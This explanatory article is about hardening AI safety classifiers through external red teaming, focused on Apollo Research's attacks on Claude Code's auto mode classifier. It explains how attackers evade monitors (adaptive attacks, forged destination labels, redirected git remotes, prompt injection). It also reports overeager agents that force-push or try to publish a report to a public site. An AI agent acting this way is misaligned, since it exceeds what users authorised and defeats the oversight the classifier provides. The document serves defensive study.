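# Using external red-team attacks to harden AI safety classifiers

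## What safety classifiers do and why outsiders attack them

A safety classifier is a model that labels text, or an action an AI system is about to take, as allowed or blocked. Developers of large language models train the main model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of making a request that get the model to answer anyway. Developers therefore run safety classifiers alongside the main model as a second line of defence. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a guarded model to answer many different forbidden questions, so an attacker does not need a new method for each one.

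Some safety classifiers judge text. An input filter checks the user's message before it reaches the main model, and an output filter checks the reply before it reaches the user. Llama Guard, an early example, is a language model that Meta trained further to label text as safe or unsafe instead of holding a conversation. A classifier built from a chatbot can keep some of the chatbot's weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available models of this sort and found that two of them wrote a full answer to the harmful request, instead of a verdict, in 11.1% and 13.6% of their responses by an automated count.

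Other safety classifiers evaluate the actions of agents. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files or using websites. These actions can do damage, such as deleting a database or putting a confidential file on a public site. An action classifier decides whether to allow a risky action before it runs. The auto mode classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is one example. An action classifier uses some or all of the trajectory, which is the record of the user's messages, the agent's actions and their results during a session. It may also need environment context, meaning facts about the setting of an action, such as whether a code repository is public.

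With agents, the threat often comes from something other than the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists threats such as agents that overstep a vague instruction and agents that mistake a shared resource for a test copy. It also lists prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent reads to divert it from the user's task.

### Counting the mistakes

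Many classifiers score each item on how likely it is to be harmful and block everything at or above a threshold. Suppose testers put 1,000 items through such a classifier, 100 of them attacks and 900 harmless. The invented counts below show the results at two thresholds, with the scores unchanged.

| | Lenient threshold (0.8) | Strict threshold (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items blocked | 80 | 92 |
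| Harmful items let through | 20 | 8 |
| – of these, attacks that reached their goal | 5 | 2 |
| Harmless items blocked | 9 | 54 |
| Harmless items let through | 891 | 846 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 6% |
| Attack success rate | 5% | 2% |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier lets through, here 20 out of 100 at the lenient threshold. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it blocks, here 9 out of 900. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their harmful goal against the whole system. It is lower than the miss rate in the table because the main model refused or bungled most of what the classifier let through.

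Let *s* be an item's score and *t* the threshold. The miss rate is the probability that *s* < *t* for a harmful item, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that *s* ≥ *t* for a harmless one. When *t* is lowered, the classifier still blocks everything it blocked before, plus any items that score between the new and old thresholds. Misses can therefore only fall or stay the same, and false alarms can only rise or stay the same. False alarms add up over a session. An agent that takes 200 harmless actions would run into about 2 wrongful blocks at the higher, more lenient threshold and about 12 at the lower, stricter one.

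Anthropic's own figures show the same trade-off between false alarms and misses in a working product. A quick check that errs toward blocking stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of 52 real harmful ones. Adding a slower second check after it cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The second check also reasons step by step before deciding, so the two setups differ in more than their threshold.

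A lower miss rate after a repair doesn't prove that a classifier has improved. A developer can get the same result by lowering the threshold *t*, which makes the classifier no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Comparisons between products have the same problem. In Young's tests, LlamaGuard-3-8B caught 21.8% of harmful prompts and correctly passed 97.3% of harmless ones, while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B caught 82.0% and passed 91.2%. One pair of figures for each classifier isn't enough to determine how much of the difference comes from telling prompts apart better and how much from blocking more readily. Evaluators usually address this by setting the classifiers to the same low false-alarm rate and comparing their miss rates. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, describes this method in its review of earlier evaluations.

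Attack success rates can also mislead, because they depend on which attacks a team tries. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a team whose first jailbreak succeeds. If the team stops there, it will report a success rate of 100%. If it also tries 99 jailbreaks that fail, it will report 1%, even though the model is equally vulnerable in both cases.

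### Why a developer's own tests are not enough

Developers test their classifiers before release and often report very high scores, but these can overstate how well a classifier handles prompts from sources it wasn't trained on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public collections of malicious and benign prompts, about 105,000 in total, and trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models as they processed those prompts. Fomin scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a randomly picked malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly picked benign one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). One classifier reached 0.997 on new prompts from the collections it was trained on. When Fomin instead left each collection out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912, which means the classifier misranked about 88 in 1,000 pairs rather than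 3.

Fomin argues that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the collections. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so any formatting quirk that identified one of these collections also revealed the correct label. Fomin trained a second classifier to guess which collection a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Several standard techniques for correcting such shortcuts failed to close the gap. Fomin works for a security vendor, Zenity, which has some interest in showing that existing tests overstate how well existing products work, but his experiment is simple and he has released the code.

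Young found larger drops by writing new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best performer on published test prompts at 91.0% correct, got only 33.8% right on his 145 new prompts, many of which disguised a harmful request as ordinary professional work. All nine models did worse on the new prompts, though IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. Because Young wrote the new prompts for the study, they may have favoured styles likely to fool the classifiers. Only 10 of the 145 were harmless, so a model that tends to allow prompts would score badly for that reason alone. This cannot explain Qwen3Guard's low score, since it caught most harmful prompts elsewhere. Young also acknowledges that he cannot prove that any model had trained on the published prompts.

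Developers can unintentionally fit a classifier to the attacks they already know, and a test drawn from the same set of attacks will not reveal the problem. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), generating more attacks automatically helped only partly, because automated attackers tended to repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that did not work.

### What outsiders add, and what they cost

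Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. An external tester is a person or organisation outside the developer that does this with the developer's agreement. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, give four reasons for hiring external testers. They discover risks that nobody had listed. They also find ways around existing defences. Testers of the image generator DALL-E 2, for example, found a category of inputs that evaded the safeguards against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened those safeguards before release. External testers bring knowledge that the developer's staff may lack, such as expertise in medicine or a region's politics. Finally, their independence makes the results easier to trust, because a company that tests its own system has a conflict of interest, or at least appears to have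 one.

The paper is OpenAI's account of its own programme and relies on individual cases. It gives no count of the weaknesses that outsiders found and employees had missed, so it cannot show how large the benefit is. Fomin's and Young's results suggest that someone who did not build a safety classifier is less likely to share its builders' idea of what an attack looks like, and that argument seems to me free of this gap.

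Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks of external red teaming. Campaigns take too much time and money for many smaller organisations. They also create information hazards, since a written record of a working jailbreak could help attackers, so developers and testers have to control who sees it. Because developers keep changing their models, findings about one version may not hold for the next. Thinking like adversaries and looking at harmful material every day can harm testers psychologically. Testers' early access to a model can also give them an unfair advantage over rivals in research or business.

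### The find-fix-verify loop

In a find-fix-verify loop, testers find successful attacks, the developer changes the classifier, and the testers attack again to check the change.

1. Developer and testers agree on scope and access: which harms count, which version the testers attack, and what they may know about it. Early versions leave more time for repairs but differ from what users will get. Released versions are the real thing, but users already have them.
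2. The testers attack and record each attempt.
3. Someone confirms the successes. An apparent miss may be no miss at all if the user had asked for the deletion, and some cases fall outside every existing policy, so that the developer must first decide what the right verdict would have been.
4. The testers divide the confirmed attacks. They hand over the shared attack set to guide the fix and keep back the held-out attack set, which the developer never sees.
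5. The developer changes the classifier.
6. The testers run the held-out attacks, and preferably some new ones, against the changed version. A batch of harmless items belongs in this round too, to catch a fix that merely blocks more.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes this kind of loop as "standard". That may overstate how common it is, because the four campaign steps that Ahmad and colleagues set out include neither a held-out set nor a second round of attacks. Their last step is to turn the findings into repeatable tests.

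Developers can make several kinds of fix in step 5. They can train the classifier on new examples, and a few successful attacks can yield many of these because a language model can write variations on each. OpenAI used this method to build tests for DALL-E 3, starting from testers' prompts. However, the classifier may learn surface features of the examples instead of what makes them harmful, a problem Fomin measured. If the classifier is a general language model working from written instructions, the developer can add or sharpen a rule, which is quick but depends on the author foreseeing the cases.

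When a harmful action and a harmless one look identical to the classifier, it must block both or allow both, so the developer has to give it more input. Apollo Research, the outside organisation that attacked Anthropic's classifier, warns in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) that extra input adds expense and delay and gives prompt injections another way in.

The remaining fixes change the system around the classifier. Wang and colleagues recommend monitoring whole trajectories, banning users who keep making harmful requests, and patching new jailbreaks before they spread. These measures can lower the attack success rate without changing the miss rate. They suit harms that build up over many requests, but help much less when a single success would be catastrophic.

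### Held-out attacks and adaptive attacks

A held-out attack set tests whether a fix works on attacks the developer could not copy from. The difficulty of the test depends on how the testers divide their attacks. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) builds two tests from the same nine sources of prompts. The first splits all the prompts at random, so training and test items share their sources. The second trains on four sources and tests on the other five. Testers who write a hundred attacks in one style and hold back half are running something close to the first test. Holding back an entire type of attack is a much harder test of the fix.

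Held-out attacks do not change, and testers have often written them before the repair existed. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to how the current defence behaves, so it tests whether someone who keeps trying can get past the classifier as it now stands. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes a non-adaptive attacker, who knows nothing of the defence and uses the same material every time, from an adaptive attacker, who may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and refines the attack separately for each defence.

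In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations of most had reported attack success rates near zero. The results of adaptive tests still depend on the attackers' skill and budget. A campaign that finds nothing gives a rough idea of how much effort an attack would take, but it doesn't show that a better-funded attacker would fail.

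## Apollo Research's attacks on the auto mode classifier

In 2026 Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking auto mode, a setting in Claude Code that has a classifier approve the agent's actions in place of the user. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file, and most users just click yes. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Some users turned the prompts off, which leaves no check on the agent's actions. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presented auto mode as a middle path between manual approval and no prompts. In August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

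### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Many actions never get as far as the classifier. As Anthropic described the design in March, Claude Code sorts each action in three steps.

1. It allows tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, along with anything the user's own rules permit. It suspends rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code it liked.
2. It allows the agent to write and edit files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect those edits later through version control.
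3. It sends everything else to the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file operations elsewhere on the machine.

Both shortcuts leave gaps. A user's narrow rules stay in force, so a rule that permits one command can also allow a damaging variant of it. Anthropic's documentation page *Configure auto mode* describes an optional setting that suspends those rules too, but adds delay. Edits to a few protected files, such as Claude Code's own configuration, no longer pass automatically.

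For the actions it does judge, the classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, meaning its commands and requests. Claude Code strips out the agent's prose so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. It also strips out tool results, such as the contents of a web page, because prompt injections arrive there. When Anthropic tested other combinations, adding the prose and the results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

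If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the job up or made up its name, because the results have been stripped. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, another documentation page, lists the project's CLAUDE.md file as an additional input. This file holds standing instructions for the agent.

The classifier has two checks. The first is quick, gives a one-word yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second is slower and rereads the same material, but it runs only on actions the first check flagged, so it can correct false alarms but can't catch anything the first check missed.

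Both checks follow written rules. The fixed part of the prompt requires the classifier to judge an action by its actual effect, so an agent cannot hide a deletion inside a harmless-looking script it has just written. In March the default list had more than twenty block rules, which covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. Narrow exceptions allow routine steps, such as installing software packages the project already lists. Anthropic later made some rules absolute, most importantly the one against sending data to outside parties. Users can override the other rules by explicit request.

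When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry rather than ending the session. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In March, it ended the run if no user was available, but according to the current documentation, Claude now keeps working without running the blocked action.

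### The baseline of March 2026

Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions before Apollo's campaign.

| Test set | Size | Measure | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

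An action is overeager when the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user allowed, for example by using a password it happened to find. The synthetic leaks are generated attempts to send private data elsewhere, many of them disguised.

The table also shows that the slower check released about 95% of the harmless actions that the quick check flagged. It wrongly released about 11% of the flagged overeager actions and 4% of the flagged synthetic leaks. We get these two figures by solving for *m*₂ in the formula for the overall miss rate, *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*m*₂, where *m*₁ is the quick check's miss rate and *m*₂ is the share of flagged harmful actions that the slower check releases.

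Anthropic calls the 17% figure "the honest number", but it comes from only 52 cases, of which the classifier missed 9, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also tuned the quick check on this set and used the set to compare designs, so it isn't held out. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, which leaves out any harm that nobody noticed. The figures also come from an older version of the product. The classifier ran on the model Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default.

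Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the classifier had correctly identified the deletion or change to shared infrastructure as dangerous, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent then force-pushes, which overwrites the project's shared history. The classifier treats the vague request as permission. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the classifier treated this as standing consent. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the prompt, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

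*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested this weakness in April, using 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, scope or risk of the action was not. Among the 160 resulting actions that the classifier judged, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of those that didn't. It blocked both kinds at about the same rate, so on these cases it was no better than chance at telling them apart. Ji and colleagues note that they chose an unusually hard workload and that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17% figure. The result does support Anthropic's diagnosis that the classifier struggles with consent.

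### The comparison with people

A miss rate of 17% may still be an improvement if the alternative is a user who approves everything. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and approving the command had no effect.

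The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Both stopped 137 of the commands, only the classifier stopped 800, only the testers stopped 6, and neither stopped 110. Adding the testers' review as a second check after the classifier would therefore have raised the total stopped only from 937 to 943. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

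The testers and the classifier were given the same commands, so easier cases can't explain the gap, and it is far too large to be chance. It is less clear how far the result applies to developers at work. The testers were handling other people's projects and had nothing to lose, whereas someone protecting their own company's database might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more alert than usual.

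The choice of commands probably favoured the classifier. Anthropic placed clearly dangerous commands in sessions where nobody had asked for them, so the study barely tests the ambiguous requests that caused most of the examined misses. It also counts only misses, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate. The result is good evidence that the classifier spots obvious danger better than people who approve commands out of habit, but not that it beats careful review, which Anthropic still recommends for high-stakes changes to live systems.

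Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often harm occurs overall in either mode.

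### Apollo's two-week pilot

Apollo's job was to find actions that the classifier would wrongly allow, whereas the study with testers used blatant commands. Apollo used three kinds of red-teaming. It inserted failures of varying severity into real coding trajectories. It ran existing benchmarks, including MonitoringBench. It also did what it calls dynamic off-policy control red-teaming. Apollo doesn't explain the term, but in AI control, the study of how to keep an untrusted AI system from doing harm, "off-policy" usually means that the harmful behaviour doesn't come from the monitored agent's normal conduct. "Dynamic" suggests attacks that unfold during the test rather than coming from a fixed list.

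To insert an attack, testers add a harmful step to the record of a real session and run the classifier on the result. Because they wrote the step themselves, they know the correct verdict. They can also produce many examples of rare failures, which helps when real sessions have supplied only 52. According to Anthropic, the pilot used three datasets covering broad failures, data exfiltration (moving private data out) and safety-related threats.

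Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), a separate study published the same month, describes a similar method. The researchers created 2,904 trajectories by inserting failures such as exposed passwords, unwanted deletions and ignored instructions into coding sessions, some of them Apollo's own and others from the SWE-chat dataset. Apollo does not say whether the pilot used any of the same material.

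Inserted attacks can be harder or easier to catch than real mistakes. Anthropic notes that the pilot's attacks were designed to find weak points and were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. But a step written by an outsider may look out of place in the session, whereas an overeager action arises from the task and can look like sensible problem-solving. In the March baseline, the classifier missed 5.7% of the synthetic leaks and 17% of the real overeager actions. The two sets also differ in the type of harm, so this is only weak evidence that tests with synthetic attacks can understate how often the classifier misses real mistakes.

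Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks together with recommendations for strengthening the classifier. It held out a separate set of attacks for a later re-test. Both organisations report that Anthropic made changes in response, and Apollo writes that Anthropic implemented the recommendations.

Apollo's account gives no miss rates from before or after the repair. Every published number about the pilot comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and released the figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Apollo also has commercial interests. Its *AI Agent Monitoring* page advertises Watcher, a monitoring tool it is building for coding agents, and Apollo says that lessons from such campaigns will feed into the tool. It is also looking for other developers who want their monitors attacked. Apollo therefore has reason both to show that outsiders find real weaknesses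 and to stay on good terms with Anthropic, an important partner. These commercial interests don't make the numbers wrong, but readers have only Anthropic's word for them.

Apollo treats the pilot as a first step and expects to repeat such campaigns when a developer ships a new monitor or when models become riskier. The changes to auto mode's classifier are a good reason to do so. Before version 2.1.203, for example, it blocked any direct push to a project's main branch. Since version 2.1.211, it has allowed pushes to most branches while still checking their content.

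### Apollo's four lessons

Apollo drew four lessons from the pilot for people who build similar monitors. Two concern weaknesses that Anthropic had acknowledged at launch. In March, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, quoted Anthropic's warning in the documentation that risky actions might get through if the user's intent was ambiguous or the classifier lacked context about the environment. Willison preferred sandboxes, which use fixed rules to limit an agent's access to files and the network.

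One lesson is that it can be hard to decide when to intervene. Suppose an agent changes a website's settings so that the next release will include unfinished draft pages. The change is harmless until the agent releases the site, and the user may want it for a preview. A classifier that blocks the edit will interrupt a lot of legitimate work, but one that waits for the release has only one chance to catch the mistake. Much of Apollo Research's own monitoring avoids this problem because a model grades the whole trajectory from 1 to 10 afterward, whereas a blocking classifier has to allow or block actions during the session.

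Auto mode allows ordinary edits inside the project, so it mostly intervenes late. This fails when the edit itself is the harmful act. In the test by Ji and colleagues, 36.8% of all actions that changed something were project edits that the classifier never saw. On clean-up tasks, agents that couldn't find the usual command-line tool edited the underlying records directly, and the miss rate reached 92.9%. Anthropic now describes an intermediate check, when the agent commits a change to the project's history or pushes it to a shared copy. The classifier then blocks changes that, once run, would leak secrets or expose more than before.

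Apollo also asks what it means for a user to authorise an action. A user might tell the agent to tidy up a project before a demonstration and then leave for the afternoon. The request probably doesn't cover deleting a colleague's old test files, but if the agent stops to ask, nothing happens until the user returns. Apollo wants monitors to obtain informed consent without interrupting tasks that can run for hours or days, though it proposes no method. Anthropic relies on the user's wording, so "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push but "clean up the repo" does not. This rule is clear, but it requires users to foresee which risky steps a long task will need.

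A user's prohibitions can also stop working during a long conversation. If a user writes "don't push until I review", the classifier will block pushes, but only if that message is still in the transcript. Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space and may drop the message. This is most likely in long unattended tasks, where the user most needs the prohibition to hold. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule in the settings for anything that must not happen.

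The trust boundary separates places where information may go from places where it may not. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, which auto mode blocked. The agent treated both as ways to deliver the same file. Apollo says that monitors must learn to distinguish public from private destinations, development from deployment, and secret, sensitive, confidential and public data. By default, auto mode trusts only the project folder and the online copies of the project that the user had set up before the session. It therefore treats a company's own storage as external until someone lists it in the settings, which can cause false alarms. Whether a destination is acceptable also depends on the kind of data, since a private repository is acceptable for a confidential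 plan but not for a password.

Apollo's remaining lesson is about how much information the monitor should get. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the same short command in two projects. In one project, the build instructions delete only files that can be regenerated, but in the other they delete the source code and its entire history. A classifier that gets only the request and the command cannot tell the two cases apart.

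Showing the classifier everything would add expense, delay and a risk of prompt injection, and Apollo warns that models handle very long inputs less well. In Anthropic's March experiments, the classifier caught fewer overeager actions when it also received the agent's prose and the tool results. After the pilot, Anthropic gave the classifier a few selected facts, such as whether a repository is public, but continued to withhold the tool results.

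## Why facts about the environment help the classifier

After the pilot, Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Anthropic added repository visibility, git state and rules for handling data. Git is the program most developers use to record a project's history, and a repository stores the project and that history. Visibility and git state describe an action's setting, and the classifier applies the data-handling rules to those facts to reach a verdict.

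### The facts and the rules

A push copies a developer's saved changes to another copy of the repository, usually on a hosting service such as GitHub. The command can look the same whether that copy is open to anyone or only to the team. If an agent has just finished a company's new pricing code, pushing it to the team's private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one publishes the code, and deleting it later doesn't remove copies other people have made. Anthropic says that before a push or a pull request (a request to merge changes into a project) runs, the classifier now checks whether its destination is public, private or trusted.

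The harm a command like `git reset --hard` can do depends on the state of the git repository. It returns a project's files to the last commit, or saved snapshot. The user loses nothing if the files haven't changed since then, but otherwise the command destroys the uncommitted edits, and git usually has no copy to restore. In June 2026 Anthropic began blocking this command when the user hadn't asked to discard local work. The classifier assumes that there is work to lose. Claude Code now also runs `git status`, which lists uncommitted changes, before such a command, and reports to the classifier whether there are any. A clean status gives the classifier a reason to drop the assumption, and uncommitted changes confirm it. Anthropic applies the same check to `rm -rf`, which deletes whole folders.

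Under the data-handling rules, a confidential plan may go into a private repository, but a password may not. The rule for passwords also covers personal data and data that others have entrusted to the user. Under Anthropic's default settings, a repository's visibility never makes it acceptable to push any of these. Many people may have access to a private repository, and its history keeps a password after someone deletes it from the current files. In a public repository, the agent may push only that repository's own work, not material it brought in from elsewhere, even if the user told it to bring that material in.

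Another rule restricts material based on its source. Content from a folder of login keys, a browser profile or an export of user data may not enter a commit, a push or the text of a pull request unless the user named both the source and the destination. This rule may be hard for the classifier to apply because Claude Code doesn't pass it the agent's file reads or their contents. The classifier may have to recognise copied material by its appearance when the agent writes it somewhere else.

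### What more attacks cannot teach

Harm in these cases depends on both the action and its setting. A classifier that receives only the action must treat identical actions alike, so it will still make some errors no matter how many attacks the developer trains it on.

In a group of actions that look identical to the classifier, let *p* be the share that are harmful and *b* the share that the classifier blocks. Because the classifier can't tell the actions apart, it blocks the same share of the harmful ones as of the harmless ones. It therefore misses *p*(1 − *b*) of the group and wrongly blocks (1 − *p*)*b*. Training can change *b* but not *p*, so the two kinds of error together always make up at least *p* or 1 − *p* of the group, whichever is smaller.

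In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 1,000 identically worded pushes of confidential code. Of these, 950 go to private repositories and are harmless, while the other 50 go to public repositories and are leaks.

| What the classifier does | Leaks missed | Harmless pushes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Allows every push | 50 | 0 |
| Blocks one push in five at random | 40 | 190 |
| Blocks every push | 0 | 950 |
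| Knows the destination and blocks public pushes | 0 | 0 |

If the classifier doesn't know a push's destination, the developer can only choose which errors to accept. Blocking every push would interrupt 950 harmless pushes to stop 50 leaks, which makes sense if one leak does more harm than 19 interruptions. Knowing the destination removes both kinds of error at once, which no change of threshold could do.

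In the same example, a repair based on attacks alone can look better than it is. If external testers give the developer 25 of the leaks to train on, the classifier may learn to block every push with that wording. It would then catch the other 25 leaks when the testers run them as a held-out set, which would look like perfect generalisation, but it would also block all 950 harmless pushes. Testers can detect this only by including harmless pushes in the second round.

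Real commands are rarely this uniform. A push may include the destination's address, and the user may have mentioned that the project is open source, so a classifier can often guess the missing fact. Error is unavoidable only in cases that still look the same after the classifier has used every available clue. Even when given the missing fact, the classifier may apply it incorrectly and reach the wrong verdict.

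### Who supplies the fact

How much an added fact helps depends on how trustworthy its source is. Suppose the destination label in the invented example is wrong 2% of the time, at random. The classifier would then miss 1 leak and block 19 harmless pushes, which is still far better than having no label. But an attacker who could set the label would mark the 50 public repositories as private and leave the rest alone. The label would still be correct in 95% of cases, but the classifier would miss every leak.

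The agent's own account is a poor source of facts about the environment, even when nobody has attacked the agent. An agent that has mistaken a shared resource for a test copy will describe the resource as a test copy, and a classifier that relied on that description would repeat the mistake it should catch. A web page is a worse source, because a stranger may have written it to mislead.

Claude Code runs `git status` itself, so the git state comes from trusted software rather than from the agent's report. It includes untracked files, which git has never recorded, even when the repository's configuration hides them. A careless or hostile configuration therefore can't hide unsaved work from the check.

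The way the classifier learns whether a repository is public seems weaker. According to the October 2026 documentation, it assumes a repository is private unless the host and name suggest otherwise or the conversation contains evidence that it is public. Claude Code withholds command output from the requests it sends to the classifier, so, according to Anthropic, the classifier doesn't see the answer when the agent looks up whether a repository is public. It does see messages from the user. This is hard to reconcile with the August announcement, which describes a check of the destination before every push. If the classifier receives no evidence that a repository is public, it will be more lenient toward confidential code, and in the invented example it would allow all 50 leaks. The rules on passwords and personal data would still apply, because they cover private repositories too.

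Facts can also go out of date during a session, sometimes because of the agent's own actions. Developers usually push code to a nickname such as "origin", which the repository's configuration links to an address. If the agent changes that address, the same harmless-looking push sends the code somewhere else. Since version 2.1.200, the classifier no longer trusts destinations that the agent added during the session.

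Sometimes the agent can write the missing fact into the command. For example, an agent may store a folder name from an earlier command's output in a variable, then try to delete the folder using that variable. The classifier never receives the output, so it can't determine what the command would delete. Since version 2.1.205, it has blocked such deletions until the user names the exact path or the agent tries again with the path written out. The classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's description, because the path in the command determines what the computer deletes.

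Organisations can supply other facts through a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs at set points in a session. A hook can attach a note to the result of a command, and the classifier treats the note as coming from the application. A company could use a hook to report who owns each job on a shared cluster, which would help when a user asks the agent to cancel "my job". The hook would have to look up the owner in a reliable record. If it copied text from a web page into the note, it would bring back the risk that Anthropic avoided by withholding tool results from the classifier.

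By November 2026, Anthropic had added a review on its own servers. Some hooks rewrite a command just before it runs, so the command that runs may differ from the one the server reviewed. Claude Code can now refuse the altered command, and the agent can resubmit it for review. Anthropic exempts some hooks.

### What users can declare

Trusted software can't find out everything the classifier needs, such as whether a company regards a certain storage service as its own. Users and administrators can therefore describe their environment in ordinary sentences in the settings. They can list the internal domains, cloud storage, services and source-control organisations they trust. A source-control organisation is a group of repositories under one account, such as all of a company's projects on GitHub.

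Until they do, the classifier may block an agent that pushes to another of the company's repositories. Anthropic recommends adding the source-control organisation and the main internal services first, because this removes the most common false alarms. Trusting a service lets the agent send data there, but not delete things on it or use its passwords.

The settings also list systems that need extra protection. Until someone names these systems, the classifier uses broad guesses, such as treating any server with "prod" in its name as live. It would then miss a live database called "atlas" and wrongly treat a practice server called "prod-demo" as live. Naming the real live systems corrects both errors.

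Anthropic also restricts where these settings can come from. The classifier reads them from the user's personal settings, the organisation's managed settings or options given at launch. It ignores settings files inside the project, because a downloaded repository could otherwise supply its own list of trusted destinations. It read one such file until version 2.1.207. The classifier still reads the project's CLAUDE.md file, so anyone who can edit that file has some influence on its verdicts.

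Writing a thorough description takes effort, so Anthropic offers a command that drafts one from the project's documentation and configuration, and from the hosts and storage names in commands the agent ran recently. The user must accept or reject the whole draft and can edit it afterwards. A hurried user could approve a destination that is in the draft only because the agent once contacted it by mistake.

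The quality of the defaults matters more as auto mode reaches more people who haven't configured anything. Starting with version 2.1.283, Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Previously, it was the starting mode only on certain plans.

### The price of a fuller view

Even if a few facts help the classifier, the drawbacks that Apollo Research warned of after the pilot are a reason not to give it everything the agent has.

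Prompt injection is the most serious of these. If the classifier reads the same web page as the agent, one hidden instruction can mislead both. Anthropic argues that the classifier seldom needs to see the page. If a page tells the agent to send the user's passwords to an outside address, the classifier can block the transfer without knowing that the page prompted it. A separate program scans incoming material for hidden instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

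A short fact carries less of this risk than a full tool result. "Unsaved work is present" leaves an attacker almost no room to insert an instruction. The full output of `git status` would leave more, because it includes file names, which contributors could have chosen. Anthropic's description suggests the classifier receives only the short fact.

Each check adds delay and expense, and longer checks add more. For every check, Claude Code sends part of the transcript and the proposed action to the classifier and waits for a reply. To save time, it reuses some verdicts. For example, the classifier's approval of a network connection to a host holds until new material enters the conversation. Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max and Team users for the classifier in August 2026, but according to the September documentation, its checks still counted toward usage on Enterprise plans and accounts that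 pay for direct model access.

A long session can also exceed the amount of text a model can process at once. Claude Code then blocks the agent's network requests until it has shortened the conversation. Shortening it may remove a message the classifier needed, such as a user's "don't push".

More information can also make the verdicts worse, as the agent's messages and the tool results did in Anthropic's March tests. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence over the verdict. This fits the danger of relying on the agent's account, but the evidence is weak. Anthropic gave no figures for the drop in performance, did not report the effects of messages and results separately, and used the set of only 52 overeager actions. The tests also ran on an older model, and a stronger one might ignore irrelevant material more reliably.

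### OpenAI's Auto-review

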